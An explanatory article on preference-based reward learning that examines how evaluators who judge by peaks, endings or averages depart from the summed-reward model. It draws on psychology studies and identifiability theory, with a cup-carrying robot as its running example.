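# Learning summed rewards from people who judge by peaks, endings or early steps

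## Summed-reward preference models and evaluators who do not sum

Preference-based reward learning is a family of methods for teaching a machine a goal that nobody has written down. A person watches two short recordings of the machine's behaviour and says which is better, repeating this hundreds or thousands of times. Software uses these choices to estimate a reward, a number for how good each moment of behaviour is, and further training pushes the machine towards behaviour with high reward. The methods belong to reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. Their best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train chatbots.

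Estimating the value of single moments from choices between whole recordings requires an assumption about how the person chose. The usual assumption is that people add up the value of every moment, weighting each equally, and prefer the recording with the larger total, apart from some noise. If people instead judge by the worst moment, the ending or the first impression, the machine trains on estimates based on a false assumption.

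### A robot with a cup

Suppose a robot carries a full cup of coffee from a counter to a table. The *state* s is the situation at one instant, including where the arm is, how fast it moves and how far the cup tilts. The *action* a is what the robot does next, such as a small turn of the wrist. The robot chooses actions using a *policy*, which gives each possible action a probability in each state. The *step reward* r(s,a) measures how good a single step is, so a smooth step towards the table might earn 3 and a spill might earn −2.

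The *return* is the sum of the step rewards along a stretch of behaviour or a whole episode, here one trip from counter to table. Some tasks discount later rewards by multiplying the reward at step t by γ^(t−1), with γ between 0 and 1. A *segment* is a finite stretch of states and actions shown to an evaluator, perhaps two seconds of video, with no reward labels. The step rewards are in the evaluator's head, and the goal is to infer them.

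### From comparisons to a reward, and from the reward to a policy

Write R(σ) for the undiscounted return of a segment σ. The summed-reward model gives the probability that the evaluator prefers segment σ¹ to segment σ² as

P(σ¹ ≻ σ²) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[R(σ¹) − R(σ²)])).

This is the logistic function of the difference in returns, and an instance of the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. If the returns are equal, each segment has a 50% chance of being preferred. The segment with the higher return has a 73% chance if it leads by 1, 88% if it leads by 2, and 98% if it leads by 4. Many papers call R(σ) the "partial return" because it covers only part of an episode.

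Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, brought the model into wide use. Their contractors compared clips of one to two seconds and took three to five seconds over each pair. A neural network guesses a reward r̂(s,a) for every step, and the guesses for a clip add up to a predicted return. The formula turns two predicted returns into a predicted choice, and training adjusts the network to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible, by minimising

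loss = −Σ log P̂(chosen segment ≻ rejected segment),

where the sum runs over all recorded comparisons. Meanwhile an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to maximise the sum of the predicted rewards, and fresh clips of the improving policy go back to the contractors. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

Suppose the current reward estimate r̂ puts the rejected clip 2 points ahead, so the person's actual choice had a predicted probability of only 12%. The derivative of the loss with respect to r̂ then has size 0.88 at every step of both clips. Training raises r̂ equally at each step of the chosen clip and lowers it equally at each step of the rejected one. If the person chose because of one moment, the other moments in the clip get the same credit, and only the pattern across many comparisons can correct this.

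Christiano and colleagues remark in a footnote that leaving out discounting could amount to assuming the person is indifferent to when things happen in a clip, and that a discounted version would also be reasonable. The plain sum has nevertheless remained the default. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, describe it as the assumption behind most of the preference-based and RLHF literature.

Chatbot training is a partial exception. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) point out in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that most of it treats a whole response as a single decision, so the differences between preference models disappear. With only one step, the sum, peak, end and mean are all the same number. The choice of rule matters when behaviour unfolds over many steps and the aim is to learn a reward for each.

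### Other ways to score a segment

Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, note that the standard preference model assumes people judge each step independently and then perform "an accurate unweighted sum". They keep the assumption because it is mathematically convenient, but say it is not well-evidenced psychology. Psychologists have long reported that people looking back on experiences are biased towards endings and intense moments. Partly to reduce any such bias in their experiments, Bewley and Lecue showed the clips side by side on an endless loop with no time limit.

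An *evaluation rule* U is a function that turns a segment's step rewards r_1, …, r_H into one score. The logistic formula stays the same except that U(σ) replaces R(σ), so evaluators differ only in their rule. Two five-step segments of the cup robot are enough to show that the rules can rank segments differently.

- In the *brisk* segment the robot snatches the cup up with a jerk (−1), carries it quickly and level for three steps (3, 3, 3), and slops some coffee as it puts the cup down (−2).
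- In the *cautious* segment it lifts the cup neatly (2), hovers for three steps without getting anywhere (0, 0, 0), and sets the cup down neatly (2).

| Evaluation rule | Score of a segment with H steps | Brisk | Cautious | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | r_1 + … + r_H | 6 | 4 | brisk |
| Mean | (r_1 + … + r_H) / H | 1.2 | 0.8 | brisk |
| Recency weights | Σ w_t r_t with w_t = γ^(H−t), here γ = 0.5 | 0.56 | 2.13 | cautious |
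| Primacy weights | Σ w_t r_t with w_t = γ^(t−1), here γ = 0.5 | 1.50 | 2.13 | cautious |
| Peak | the r_t furthest from zero, with its sign | 3 | 2 | brisk |
| End | r_H | −2 | 2 | cautious |
| Peak-end | half the peak plus half the end | 0.5 | 2 | cautious |

An evaluator who sums the step rewards picks the brisk segment 88% of the time, while one who judges by the ending picks the cautious segment 98% of the time, even though they agree on the value of each step.

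The recency weights come from *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark that tests learning algorithms on simulated evaluators with various quirks. It uses a mild γ of 0.9, which still leaves the brisk segment ahead, 4.66 to 3.31. The preference reverses only when γ drops below about 0.72, so a real bias of this kind can leave many choices unchanged. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) goes further, using a neural network to compute the weights from the whole segment. Its model reduces to the standard one if every weight is 1 and the reward depends only on the current state and action.

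Definitions of the peak vary. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, model duration neglect with a rule that, in its extreme case, takes the largest step reward as the peak, so a spill could never be the peak if anything better happened. In the table's version, a bad moment can also be the peak, and if a good and a bad moment tie, the later one is used. The equal split in the peak-end rule is also a convention. *Decision-making with distorted memory* (2021) describes the rule more loosely, as a weighted average of the most intense moment and the final part.

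Sum and mean agree in the table because both segments have five steps. They always agree for segments of equal length, since dividing by H only changes the scale, but they can disagree when lengths differ. Suppose the brisk robot first waits five steps, each worth 0.1. Its sum rises to 6.5, while its mean falls to 0.65, below the cautious segment's 0.8. Its peak, end and peak-end scores do not change. This is *duration neglect*, in which the overall judgement is insensitive to how long the experience lasted. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, 2026) uses the mean of step values to score stretches of robot movement when learning from people's corrections.

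### Additive rules and the peak

Position weights are a mild departure from the sum. They vary from step to step, but the score is still additive, meaning that each step's contribution does not depend on the other steps. If the brisk robot's pick-up improves from −1 to 2, the sum gains 3, the primacy score gains 3 and the recency score gains 0.19, and these gains would be the same in any other five-step segment. The end rule is also additive, with a weight of 1 on the last step and 0 elsewhere. If the state includes a clock that counts steps since the segment began, a position-weighted score even becomes a plain sum, because w_t r(s,a) is then just another step reward.

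No such repair works for the peak, because how much a step contributes depends on the other steps in the segment. The better pick-up adds nothing to the brisk segment's peak score, since 3 is still the most extreme value. Raising one of the hovering steps from 0 to 3 adds 1 to the cautious segment's peak, but it would add nothing in a segment that already had a 3.

Two-step segments are enough to prove that no substitute step reward can have sums equal to the peak. Two steps worth 1 each have a peak of 1, so the substitute would have to give each of them 0.5. Two steps worth 3 each have a peak of 3, so it would have to give each of those 1.5. A segment with one step of each kind then has a substitute sum of 2 but a peak of 3. Adding the same constant to every segment's score does not help. Letting the substitute depend on when a step happens does not help in general either, because a step's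 effect on the peak depends on how its reward compares with those of the other steps, not on timing.

A small change in one step can also make the peak score jump. Suppose the brisk robot's spill is slightly worse, −3.2 instead of −2. The brisk segment still has the higher sum, 4.8 to 4, but the spill is now its most extreme moment, so its peak score drops from 3 to −3.2 and an evaluator who judges by peaks reverses their preference. The peak term carries half of this jump into the peak-end score.

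The rule for combining rewards affects what an agent should do as well as how people judge. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows three paths through a small environment and scores each by sum, mean, maximum and other rules. The best path changes with the rule, even though the rewards in the environment stay the same.

### Two meanings of "myopic"

Writers on reward learning call evaluators "myopic", or short-sighted, for different reasons, and two of them need separating.

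One meaning of "myopic" is that early steps in a segment count for more than later ones. Chan and colleagues use the word this way for people who are planning, and model myopia as heavy discounting or as a short horizon beyond which rewards count for nothing. Applied to someone judging a clip, this gives the primacy weights in the table. Lee and colleagues use "myopic" for the opposite pattern, in which an evaluator remembers the end of the clip best, and *RIME* (2024), a later method for coping with unreliable preferences, uses the word as they do. The terms "primacy" and "recency" avoid this ambiguity.

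The other meaning concerns what lies beyond the segment. Suppose the clip ends just as the robot has put the cup down, upright and without a drop spilled, but half over the edge of the table. Every step in the clip was fine, and the next one will not be. An evaluator who looks only at the clip ignores this. One who looks ahead scores the segment by something like

U(σ) = r_1 + … + r_H + V(s_end),

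where V(s_end) is the reward the evaluator expects after the final state. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, call this the bootstrapped return. The value V may rest on false beliefs. In their example a robot on a grid is looking for treasure, and which of two paths a person prefers depends on whether they think that a robot leaving at the left edge reappears on the right.

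In this second sense, the summed-reward model itself describes a myopic evaluator. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues illustrate this in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. One clip ends just before the car crashes, and in the other the car escapes with a scrape. The first clip has the higher summed reward, but most people would presumably prefer the second, so the mismatch arises because the evaluator looks ahead. Marklund and Van Roy interpret some of Christiano and colleagues' results the same way, because the rewards learned there seem to include rewards people only anticipated.

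Looking ahead is easy to mistake for an end rule because both make the last frame matter more. They differ on the clip that ends with the cup on the table's edge. The end rule scores it well because its final step is good, while the bootstrapped return scores it badly because of what comes next.

### Hidden, distorted, lost

One problem with learning from evaluators who do not sum rewards is that their choices may leave parts of the true reward hidden. A reward is *identifiable* if unlimited comparisons of a given kind would determine it, up to stated transformations. Someone who judges only by endings never reveals how they value a step that cannot come last in a clip, so no fitting method can recover that value from their choices.

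Another question is how the step reward that the standard method learns from such data differs from the true one. The method's model is *misspecified* here, meaning that its assumptions do not match how the evaluators chose. With unlimited data, the method still settles on some step reward, called the *fitted reward*.

The third question is what the difference costs. A fitted reward exactly twice the true one is wrong at every step and perfectly harmless, because the same policy is best under both. A small error at one decisive moment may send the robot down the wrong path every time. The measure is *policy regret*, the true expected return that a policy gives up compared with the best available one. (Knox and colleagues also speak of "regret", but for a score of single segments: how far the actions in a clip fall short of optimal ones.)

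All three questions need a standard of truth. Unless stated otherwise, that standard is that the robot should maximise the expected sum of the evaluator's step rewards over the whole episode. This is the usual view in reinforcement learning, and *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, 2022) examines when goals in general can take this form. On the usual view, a peak-end evaluator has the right values but reports them through a rule that distorts them, though some hold that the evaluator's own rule is the true objective.

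## How people combine moments into one judgement

Most of the evidence on how far real evaluators depart from the plain sum comes from psychologists who asked people to look back on pain, films, pictures or ordinary weeks. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) used the sum as their benchmark and derived from it a principle they call temporal monotonicity, under which an extra moment of misery should make an experience worse overall and an extra moment of pleasure should make it better. A simple test of this principle is to add mild pain to the end of a painful episode and see whether people like the episode less.

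### The cold-water experiment

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) ran that test on 32 male students in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*. In the short trial, a student held one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he did the same with the other hand, then kept it there for another 30 seconds while the water warmed by about one degree but was still unpleasant. Nobody told the students about this difference. The experimenters varied which trial came first and which hand was used for each. During each trial, the student turned a dial to report his discomfort on a scale from 0 to 14. After both trials, he chose which one to repeat.

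Discomfort was about 8.4 after 60 seconds in both trials, and fell by an average of 2.65 points during the long trial's extra 30 seconds. Of the 32 students, 22 (69%) chose to repeat the long trial. In a second run without the dial, 24 of 37 made the same choice.

An evaluator who adds up discomfort would never choose the long trial. Logistic noise would produce some such choices, but always fewer than half, so it cannot explain why most students chose the long trial. Their choices also fit a peak-end evaluator. Among the 21 students whose discomfort fell by two points or more, 17 chose the long trial. The other 11 felt little or no relief, so for them both trials had about the same worst moment and the same ending, and they split 6 to 5 in favour of the short one. Most students could tell which trial had lasted longer but gave duration little weight.

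The experiment rules out the sum but doesn't establish the peak-end rule. Someone who judged only by the ending would also pick the long trial, as would someone with steep enough recency weights. So would someone who judged by the mean, if the last half minute was less uncomfortable on average than the first minute.

An earlier experiment by Varey and Kahneman, summarised by Kahneman and colleagues, distinguishes slightly better between the mean and the peak-end rule. Participants read a series of discomfort ratings from 0 to 10, supposedly given by another person every five minutes, and judged the whole episode. They judged the series 2-5-8-4 to be much less unpleasant than 2-5-8. The extra rating raises the sum from 15 to 19. It lowers the mean only from 5 to 4.75 but the peak-end score from 8 to 6, so the peak-end rule fits the large difference in judgements better. Across all the episodes,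 an equally weighted combination of peak and end explained 94% of the variance in the judgements, and adding duration explained only 3% more.

### The meta-analysis

Many later studies support this. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined 174 effect sizes and found a correlation of 0.58 between peak-end scores and overall judgements (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.66). Duration had essentially no effect. The first moment and the least intense moment both predicted judgements less well than peak and end did, which is evidence against primacy weights as a general account. An earlier version of the same work, Alaybek's *A Meta-analysis of the Peak-End Rule and its Boundary Conditions* (2020), drew on 85 studies of peaks and 95 of endings and found a correlation of 0.57.

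A correlation of 0.58 means peak-end scores account for about a third of the variance in people's judgements. It does not give the weights in an evaluation rule. The plain average of all the moments predicted judgements about as well, so the data would look roughly the same if people averaged.

### Why an average can pass for a peak-end score

Two rules can predict equally well because their scores rise and fall together. Cojuharenco and Ryvkin (2008), in *Peak-End rule versus average utility*, identified two conditions that produce this. First, people perceive the same stimuli differently, so someone who enjoys things more tends to have a higher peak, ending and average. Second, impressions persist, each carrying over into the next. Using data from earlier research, they found that peak-end and average scores are strongly associated in practice as well as in theory.

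A short calculation for the ending shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose an experience has n moments, all with the same variance, and every pair of moments has the same correlation ρ. The covariance between the last moment and the mean then equals the variance of the mean, so

correlation(end, mean) = (standard deviation of the mean) / (standard deviation of one moment) = √[(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n].

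When 70 moments are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), the correlation between the last moment and the sum of all 70 is only 0.12. When every pair of moments has a correlation of ρ = 0.4, it rises to 0.64, although the last moment is still one of 70.

In *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!* (Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues, 2025), 1,889 people reported how happy they felt several times a day for four weeks, about 70 reports each. The standard deviation was 0.77 for people's averages and 1.24 for their last reports, so the formula predicts a correlation of 0.62 between the two. The measured correlation was 0.63. The happiest single report had a correlation of 0.57 with the overall average, while the best week and the last week each had a correlation of almost 0.9 with it.

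After the four weeks, the participants rated how happy they were in general, and this rating correlated at 0.68 with their average report. The average itself correlated at 0.63 with the last report and 0.57 with the best one. If the general rating were just the average plus unrelated noise, it would therefore still correlate with the last report at 0.68 × 0.63 = 0.43 and with the best report at 0.68 × 0.57 = 0.39. A researcher who measured only peaks and endings would probably report a peak-end effect. The actual correlations were 0.51 and 0.48, so averaging explains most of the apparent effect here, but not all of it.

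Scharbert and colleagues measured what the best and last reports added beyond the mean, using a regression that included all three predictors. The standardised weights were 0.52 for the mean, 0.13 for the best report and 0.14 for the last one. Adding the best and last reports raised the explained variance from 45.7% to 48.1%, a small gain but a clear one in a sample of this size. The result also depended on the question, because the best and last reports had no detectable extra weight when the researchers asked participants to estimate their average response over the four weeks.

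### From correlations to weights

For use in a formal model, the regression can be rewritten as a mixed evaluation rule,

U(σ) = a × mean + b × peak + c × end, with a + b + c = 1.

Dividing each standardised weight by the standard deviation of its predictor and rescaling gives about a = 0.68, b = 0.21 and c = 0.11. Most of the weight is on the mean, but it is spread over some 70 reports, so each gets about 1%. The last report gets that 1% plus its own 11%, or roughly twelve times the weight of an ordinary one. Part of this extra weight may reflect mood, if people still felt the same when they filled in the final questionnaire as they had in their last report.

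*Retrospective Evaluation of Sequential Events and the Influence of Preference-Dependent Working Memory* (Lim, Yoon and colleagues, 2020) estimated weights more directly. In the study, 66 heterosexual men rated photographs of women for attractiveness, then watched four of the pictures in a row, 1.3 seconds each, and rated their overall satisfaction. Because the researchers already had a rating for every picture, they could fit a weight to each position in the sequence. They also fitted weights by rank, from the least to the most liked of the four. The recency row in the table is for comparison and uses the decay rate of the simulated evaluators in *B-Pref*.

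| Weights | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Fitted by position | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Recency, γ = 0.9 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Fitted by rank, least to most liked | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.38 |

The position weights are slightly higher for later pictures, with at most a small primacy effect. The rank weights favour the best picture more strongly. But neither set of weights predicted the men's ratings much better than a plain average. The correlations were 0.74 for the position weights, 0.75 for the rank weights and 0.72 for the average, and the differences were not statistically significant. The best picture alone had a correlation of 0.51, and the last picture alone 0.43. The average also did better than the peak-end score for sequences of seven pictures and for runs of up to 100.

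The match with γ = 0.9 holds for four pictures and does not support 0.9 per step in general. Over 50 steps, the same γ gives the first step less than 1% of the weight of the last, a far stronger bias than any in the table. Interpreting a decay rate therefore requires knowing how long a step is and how many steps the evaluator sees.

Lim and colleagues also found that different rules can make similar predictions. In sequences with one standout picture, the predictions of the position weights and the rank weights had correlations above 0.8. In sequences that zigzagged between better and worse pictures, the correlation dropped to 0.43, and the researchers could tell the two apart only in these sequences. This makes it harder to estimate the rule from ordinary behaviour, where standout moments may be more common than zigzags. Most of the men seemed to use a mixture of the two patterns, while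 a few fitted only one.

### Pleasant and complicated experiences

Peaks and endings seem to matter less when the experience is pleasant or varied. *No Peak-End Rule for Simple Positive Experiences Observed in Children and Adults* (Mah, 2019) reports three experiments with 988 people aged 2 to 97. The peak-end rule predicts that a very desirable gift followed by a less desirable one will please people less than the first gift alone, because the ending is worse. No age group showed this effect. The result also conflicts with averaging, since the second gift lowers the mean, but it is consistent with summing.

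*From Experience to Memory* found that people's average feeling during a virtual-reality film was the best predictor of nearly every overall judgement they made about it. The exception was how pleasant they said the film was right after watching it, which their peak feeling predicted best. Research summarised in *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* similarly found that an average weighted by duration best predicts how people rate a whole day, and that they largely ignore how the day ended.

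The evidence therefore supports a wide range of weights, from an equal split between peak and end, with none on the mean, to plain averaging. The equal split worked very well for series of discomfort ratings. For pictures and everyday happiness, the mean seems to carry at least two thirds of the weight, the peak up to about a fifth, and the ending around a tenth or less.

Even moderate weights like these can decide a close comparison. The mixture from the happiness data gives the brisk cup robot a score of 1.21 and the cautious one 1.18. The brisk robot leads by 0.4 on the mean alone, so the extra weight on peak and end removes over nine tenths of its lead.

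### From pain to robots

Judging a robot differs from remembering one's own pain because nothing happens to the evaluator, but people also use peaks and endings when they judge what happens to others. The readers of discomfort ratings did so, as did doctors and nurses in a colonoscopy study that Kahneman and colleagues describe. The procedures lasted 4 to 69 minutes, and the staff's estimates of a patient's total discomfort followed the worst and final moments and were unrelated to duration. This is probably the best evidence that the pattern extends to observers, though it concerns suffering rather than how well someone performed a task.

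The format of the comparisons also matters. Lim and colleagues cite experiments in which the peak-end bias vanished when people watched without distraction, and one in which it appeared with numbers but not with graphs. These findings weaken the case for applying the result on discomfort ratings to video. A clip of one or two seconds is easy to hold in mind, so people should be more likely to judge it by something like an average, which ranks clips of equal length in the same order as the sum. However, evaluators judge clips immediately, and the article on outpatient care cites a finding that peaks and endings predict judgements best after short delays and lose their predictive power somewhere between three and seven weeks.

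Weights fitted to people's judgements of artificial agents would be stronger evidence than any of these analogies. Kim and colleagues fitted weights to human comparisons of agent clips, but they fitted a separate set for each clip, so their results don't give a single curve of weight by position. Bewley and Lecue give a practical reason for starting from equal weights: before seeing any data, one cannot know which steps made a person like a clip, and equal weights are the weakest assumption.

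Endings may count most in tasks with a clear goal. Kahneman and colleagues suggest that when an episode ends in disappointment, people may disregard the good feelings of hoping for success and judge by the ending alone. If a robot carries the cup perfectly across the room but drops it at the table, people might judge it only by the drop, and a weight of one tenth on the ending would then be much too low.

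## What comparisons reveal when evaluators do sum

Even when an evaluator adds up the rewards from every step, as the summed-reward model assumes, their comparisons may not fully determine the reward. How much they determine depends on which segments the evaluator compares and how noisy the choices are. Some of what remains undetermined has no effect on which policy is best. These results give a baseline for studying evaluators who do not sum.

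### Sorting rewards into groups

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) gives a general method for such questions. It treats a data source as a function f that takes a reward and returns the data, in unlimited amounts, that an evaluator with this reward would produce. For comparisons, f(r) is the list of choice probabilities for every pair of segments. If two rewards have the same f(r), no algorithm can use the data to tell them apart. All conceivable rewards therefore fall into groups with the same f(r), and an algorithm can learn at most which group contains the true reward. It then picks a reward from that group, which may not be the true one.

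The intended use of the reward also sorts rewards into groups. Let h(r) be the result of that use, for example the set of best policies under r. Rewards with the same h(r) serve the purpose equally well. Learning is safe if rewards that produce the same data always give the same result:

if f(r₁) = f(r₂), then h(r₁) = h(r₂).

Indistinguishable rewards are then equally useful, so it doesn't matter which of them the algorithm picks. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) takes the same approach to comparisons with four possible answers. It first works out which rewards produce the same choices, then what one can guarantee despite the ambiguity.

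The theorems of Skalse and colleagues assume finitely many states and actions, unlimited data, and a known discount factor. The results for noisy choices also assume that evaluators follow the logistic formula exactly, with a known amount of noise. A step's reward may depend on the next state s′ as well as on the current state s and the action a.

### Segments of every length

Comparisons are most informative when the evaluator sees every pair of possible segments, whatever their starting points and lengths. Skalse and colleagues prove that these comparisons fix the reward of every step that can occur in the environment. Their proof uses only comparisons between a one-step segment and an empty one. The empty segment has a return of 0, so if the evaluator prefers the single step with probability p, the logistic formula gives

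r = log(p / (1 − p)).

A step that beats the empty segment 73% of the time is worth 1, and one that beats it 95% of the time is worth about 3. The data determine the reward of every step except impossible ones, such as the cup jumping to the table by itself.

Comparing single steps gives all the differences between step rewards. One comparison between segments of unequal length then fixes the overall level, because adding a constant to every step changes the longer segment's return by more. This avoids asking people whether they prefer a step to nothing at all, which would be an odd question.

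Watching an expert act reveals less about the reward than these comparisons do. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), behaviour alone determines the reward only up to a state-dependent potential, however rich the data. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result to very general state and action spaces, where behaviour also leaves the rewards of steps the expert never takes undetermined.

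### Potential shaping and whole episodes

Potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, changes a reward without changing the best policy. It assigns every state a number Φ(s), the potential, which must be 0 in terminal states, where an episode ends. The new step reward is

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose the cup robot's world has three states: the cup is on the counter, on a tray halfway across the room, or on the table, where the episode ends. The robot can carry the cup straight to the table or put it down on the tray first. It can also wait at the tray. The potentials are 2 for the counter, 10 for the tray and 0 for the table, and there is no discounting.

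| Step | True reward | Change in potential | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter to table | 3 | 0 − 2 = −2 | 1 |
| Counter to tray | 1 | 10 − 2 = 8 | 9 |
| Waiting at the tray | −1 | 10 − 10 = 0 | −1 |
| Tray to table | 4 | 0 − 10 = −10 | −6 |

The shaped reward leaves the best policy unchanged, although it looks absurd because it gives 9 for reaching the tray and −6 for delivering the cup. The direct route was worth 3 and is now worth 1, while the route via the tray was worth 5 and is now worth 3. Both lose 2, which is the potential of the counter. At the tray, delivering at once was worth 4 and waiting first was worth 3. These values are now −6 and −7, so delivering at once is still better.

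This works for any potential because the potentials of the states in between cancel. For a segment of n steps from s_0 to s_n,

new return = old return + γⁿΦ(s_n) − Φ(s_0).

If the episode reaches a terminal state, the final potential is 0. If it goes on forever and γ is below 1, the factor γⁿ shrinks to 0. Either way, only −Φ(s_0) remains, which depends only on the robot's starting state. Every policy's expected return from a given state therefore changes by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. This is true even when outcomes are random, because the equation holds for each episode separately.

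An evaluator who compares only whole episodes cannot reveal such a change. In the example, the evaluator chooses the tray route over the direct one 88% of the time under either reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that logistic comparisons of whole episodes determine the reward except for potential shaping that gives every possible starting state the same potential, and except for the rewards of steps that no episode can reach.

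The condition on starting states matters if some episodes begin with the cup already on the tray. Under the true reward, the best episode from the counter is worth 5 and the best one from the tray is worth 4, so the evaluator prefers the counter episode 73% of the time. Under the shaped reward, they are worth 3 and −6, so the evaluator would almost always prefer the counter episode. The evaluator's choices would therefore rule out this shaping. Comparing two single steps would also rule it out, because the evaluator prefers "tray to table" to "counter to tray" 95% of the time, while the shaped reward predicts the reverse.

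Whole-episode comparisons are therefore informative enough to find the best policy in the environment where people made them, but they may not be enough in a different environment. If the robot moves to a kitchen where it can reach states that no training episode could reach, the comparisons provide no information about the rewards in those states.

### Choices without noise

A perfectly consistent evaluator reveals less than a noisy one. Under the logistic formula, how often the evaluator chooses one segment over another shows how large the difference in their returns is. Without noise, the better segment wins every time, whether it leads by 1 or by 100. Noiseless choices add no information to the noisy choice probabilities, because the better segment is already identifiable as the one that wins more than half the time.

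Skalse and colleagues show that noiseless comparisons of all possible segments never determine the scale of the reward. In some environments, the comparisons would also come out the same after any change to the step rewards that preserves their order and keeps zeros at zero. Changing the scale doesn't affect which policy is best, but other changes can when outcomes are random.

Knox and colleagues give an example with two actions. The safe action always yields 0, while the risky one yields either a loss of 10 or a win, with equal probability. If the win is worth 11, the risky action has an expected reward of 0.5 and is better. If the win is worth 9, its expected reward is −0.5 and the safe action is better. A noiseless evaluator ranks the outcomes the same way in both cases, with the win first and the loss last.

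The problem can arise without chance if segments have a fixed length. Following another construction by Knox and colleagues, suppose a robot can quit at once for a reward of −10 or finish in two steps. Finishing is better if each step has a reward of −4, and quitting is better if each has a reward of −6. An evaluator who sees one step at a time prefers either step towards finishing to quitting in both cases, so their choices don't reveal which policy is better.

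The noise helps only if it appears in the data. In simulations on small grids, Knox and colleagues gave the robot a safe exit with a reward of 50 and risky exits that gave one of two rewards with equal probability. Simulated evaluators who summed rewards made 3,000 comparisons per grid. When the risky exits gave 1,000 or −50, the summed-reward model produced a near-optimal policy in none of the ten grids, with or without noise in the choices. When they gave 100 or −1,000, it succeeded in all ten grids with noise and in none without. In two other settings it always succeeded.

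Learning probably fails despite the noise because the gaps in total reward are so large. If one segment leads by 50, a logistic evaluator picks the other about once in 5 × 10²¹ comparisons, so 3,000 comparisons are far too few to show whether the lead is 50 or 950. The theorem also depends on the exact form of the noise, and Skalse and colleagues warn that many other kinds do not give the same information about the size of a gap.

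We can also learn sizes by asking people to choose between gambles, such as a guaranteed result and an even chance of a win or a loss. Even noiseless choices between all such gambles over whole episodes determine the reward only up to its scale, potential shaping with the same potential in every starting state, and the rewards of unreachable steps.

### The constant hidden by equal-length segments

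Preference datasets commonly pair segments of equal length. Adding a constant c to the reward at every step then changes the return of both n-step segments by cn, so the difference between the returns stays the same, and so do the choice probabilities. With discounting, both returns change by c(1 + γ + … + γ^(n−1)), which also cancels. We therefore can't determine c from equal-length comparisons, however many we collect.

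Adding c to the reward at every step is harmless if all episodes have the same length, because every policy's total changes by the same amount. It is also harmless if episodes never end and γ is below 1, because it is then equivalent to potential shaping with a potential of −c/(1 − γ) in every state. This equivalence fails if episodes can end, because terminal states must have a potential of 0.

When episodes can end at different times, the constant can change the best policy. In the cup example, subtracting 3 from every true reward makes the direct route worth 0 and the tray route −1, so the robot should go straight to the table. Adding 2 instead makes each step of waiting at the tray earn 1, so an undiscounted robot can collect unlimited reward by never delivering the cup. Equal-length comparisons cannot distinguish either of these rewards from the true one.

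Knox and colleagues found this problem in human data. Their participants compared segments from a delivery game in which a vehicle moves around a grid, gaining 50 points for reaching its destination, losing 50 for hitting a sheep and losing 1 for each ordinary move. The researchers scored policies on a scale where random moves get 0 and the best policy gets 1. Before they filtered out any pairs, a tenth of the data was enough for the summed-reward model to produce a near-optimal policy. When they removed the pairs containing a segment that ended early, its score fell to −12.7, far worse than moving at random. A model based on how far each action falls short of the best one scored 0.999 on the same reduced data.

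Segments that end early help because the algorithm pads them with blank steps whose reward is fixed at 0. Adding a constant c to the reward of every real step then raises the total by only c for a three-step segment that ends after one real step, compared with 3c for a segment with three real steps.

With unlimited logistic comparisons, blank steps can remove the ambiguity completely. Suppose two step rewards predict the same choices among all n-step segments, including those that run past the end of the episode, and let d be their difference at each step. Then d must have the same sum over every segment. That sum is 0 for a segment of only blank steps, so it is 0 for every segment. A segment with one real step and n − 1 blank ones therefore has d = 0 at its real step. Adding real steps one at a time, backwards from the end, shows that d = 0 at every step from which the episode can still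 end.

The weak point is the assumption that people value the time after the end at 0. Knox and colleagues note that this may be wrong if finishing frees the robot for other useful work. Other common practices, such as normalising the learned rewards or penalising large ones, also settle on a constant but give no evidence that it is the right one.

Comparisons of one-step segments also don't reveal the discount factor, because discounting affects only later steps. Two people who value single steps identically but differ in how much they care about the future would make the same choices between these segments, even if different policies are best for them.

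### When a wrong model is good enough

All these results assume that evaluators sum rewards. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) extends the framework to algorithms with false assumptions. The paper is mainly about learning rewards from behaviour, but its definitions apply to any data source, including comparisons.

Let f be the model that the algorithm assumes, such as the summed-reward model, and let g be the process that actually produces the data. As before, h(r) is the result of using the reward r. The model f is *robust to misspecification* with g if it meets four conditions:

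1. If f(r₁) = g(r₂), then h(r₁) = h(r₂). Whenever an evaluator with the true reward r₂ leads the algorithm to infer r₁, the inferred reward serves the purpose equally well.
2. For any data that g can produce, there is some reward for which f would produce the same data.
3. The model would be safe if it were true, so f(r₁) = f(r₂) implies h(r₁) = h(r₂).
4. The model is in fact wrong, so f and g differ.

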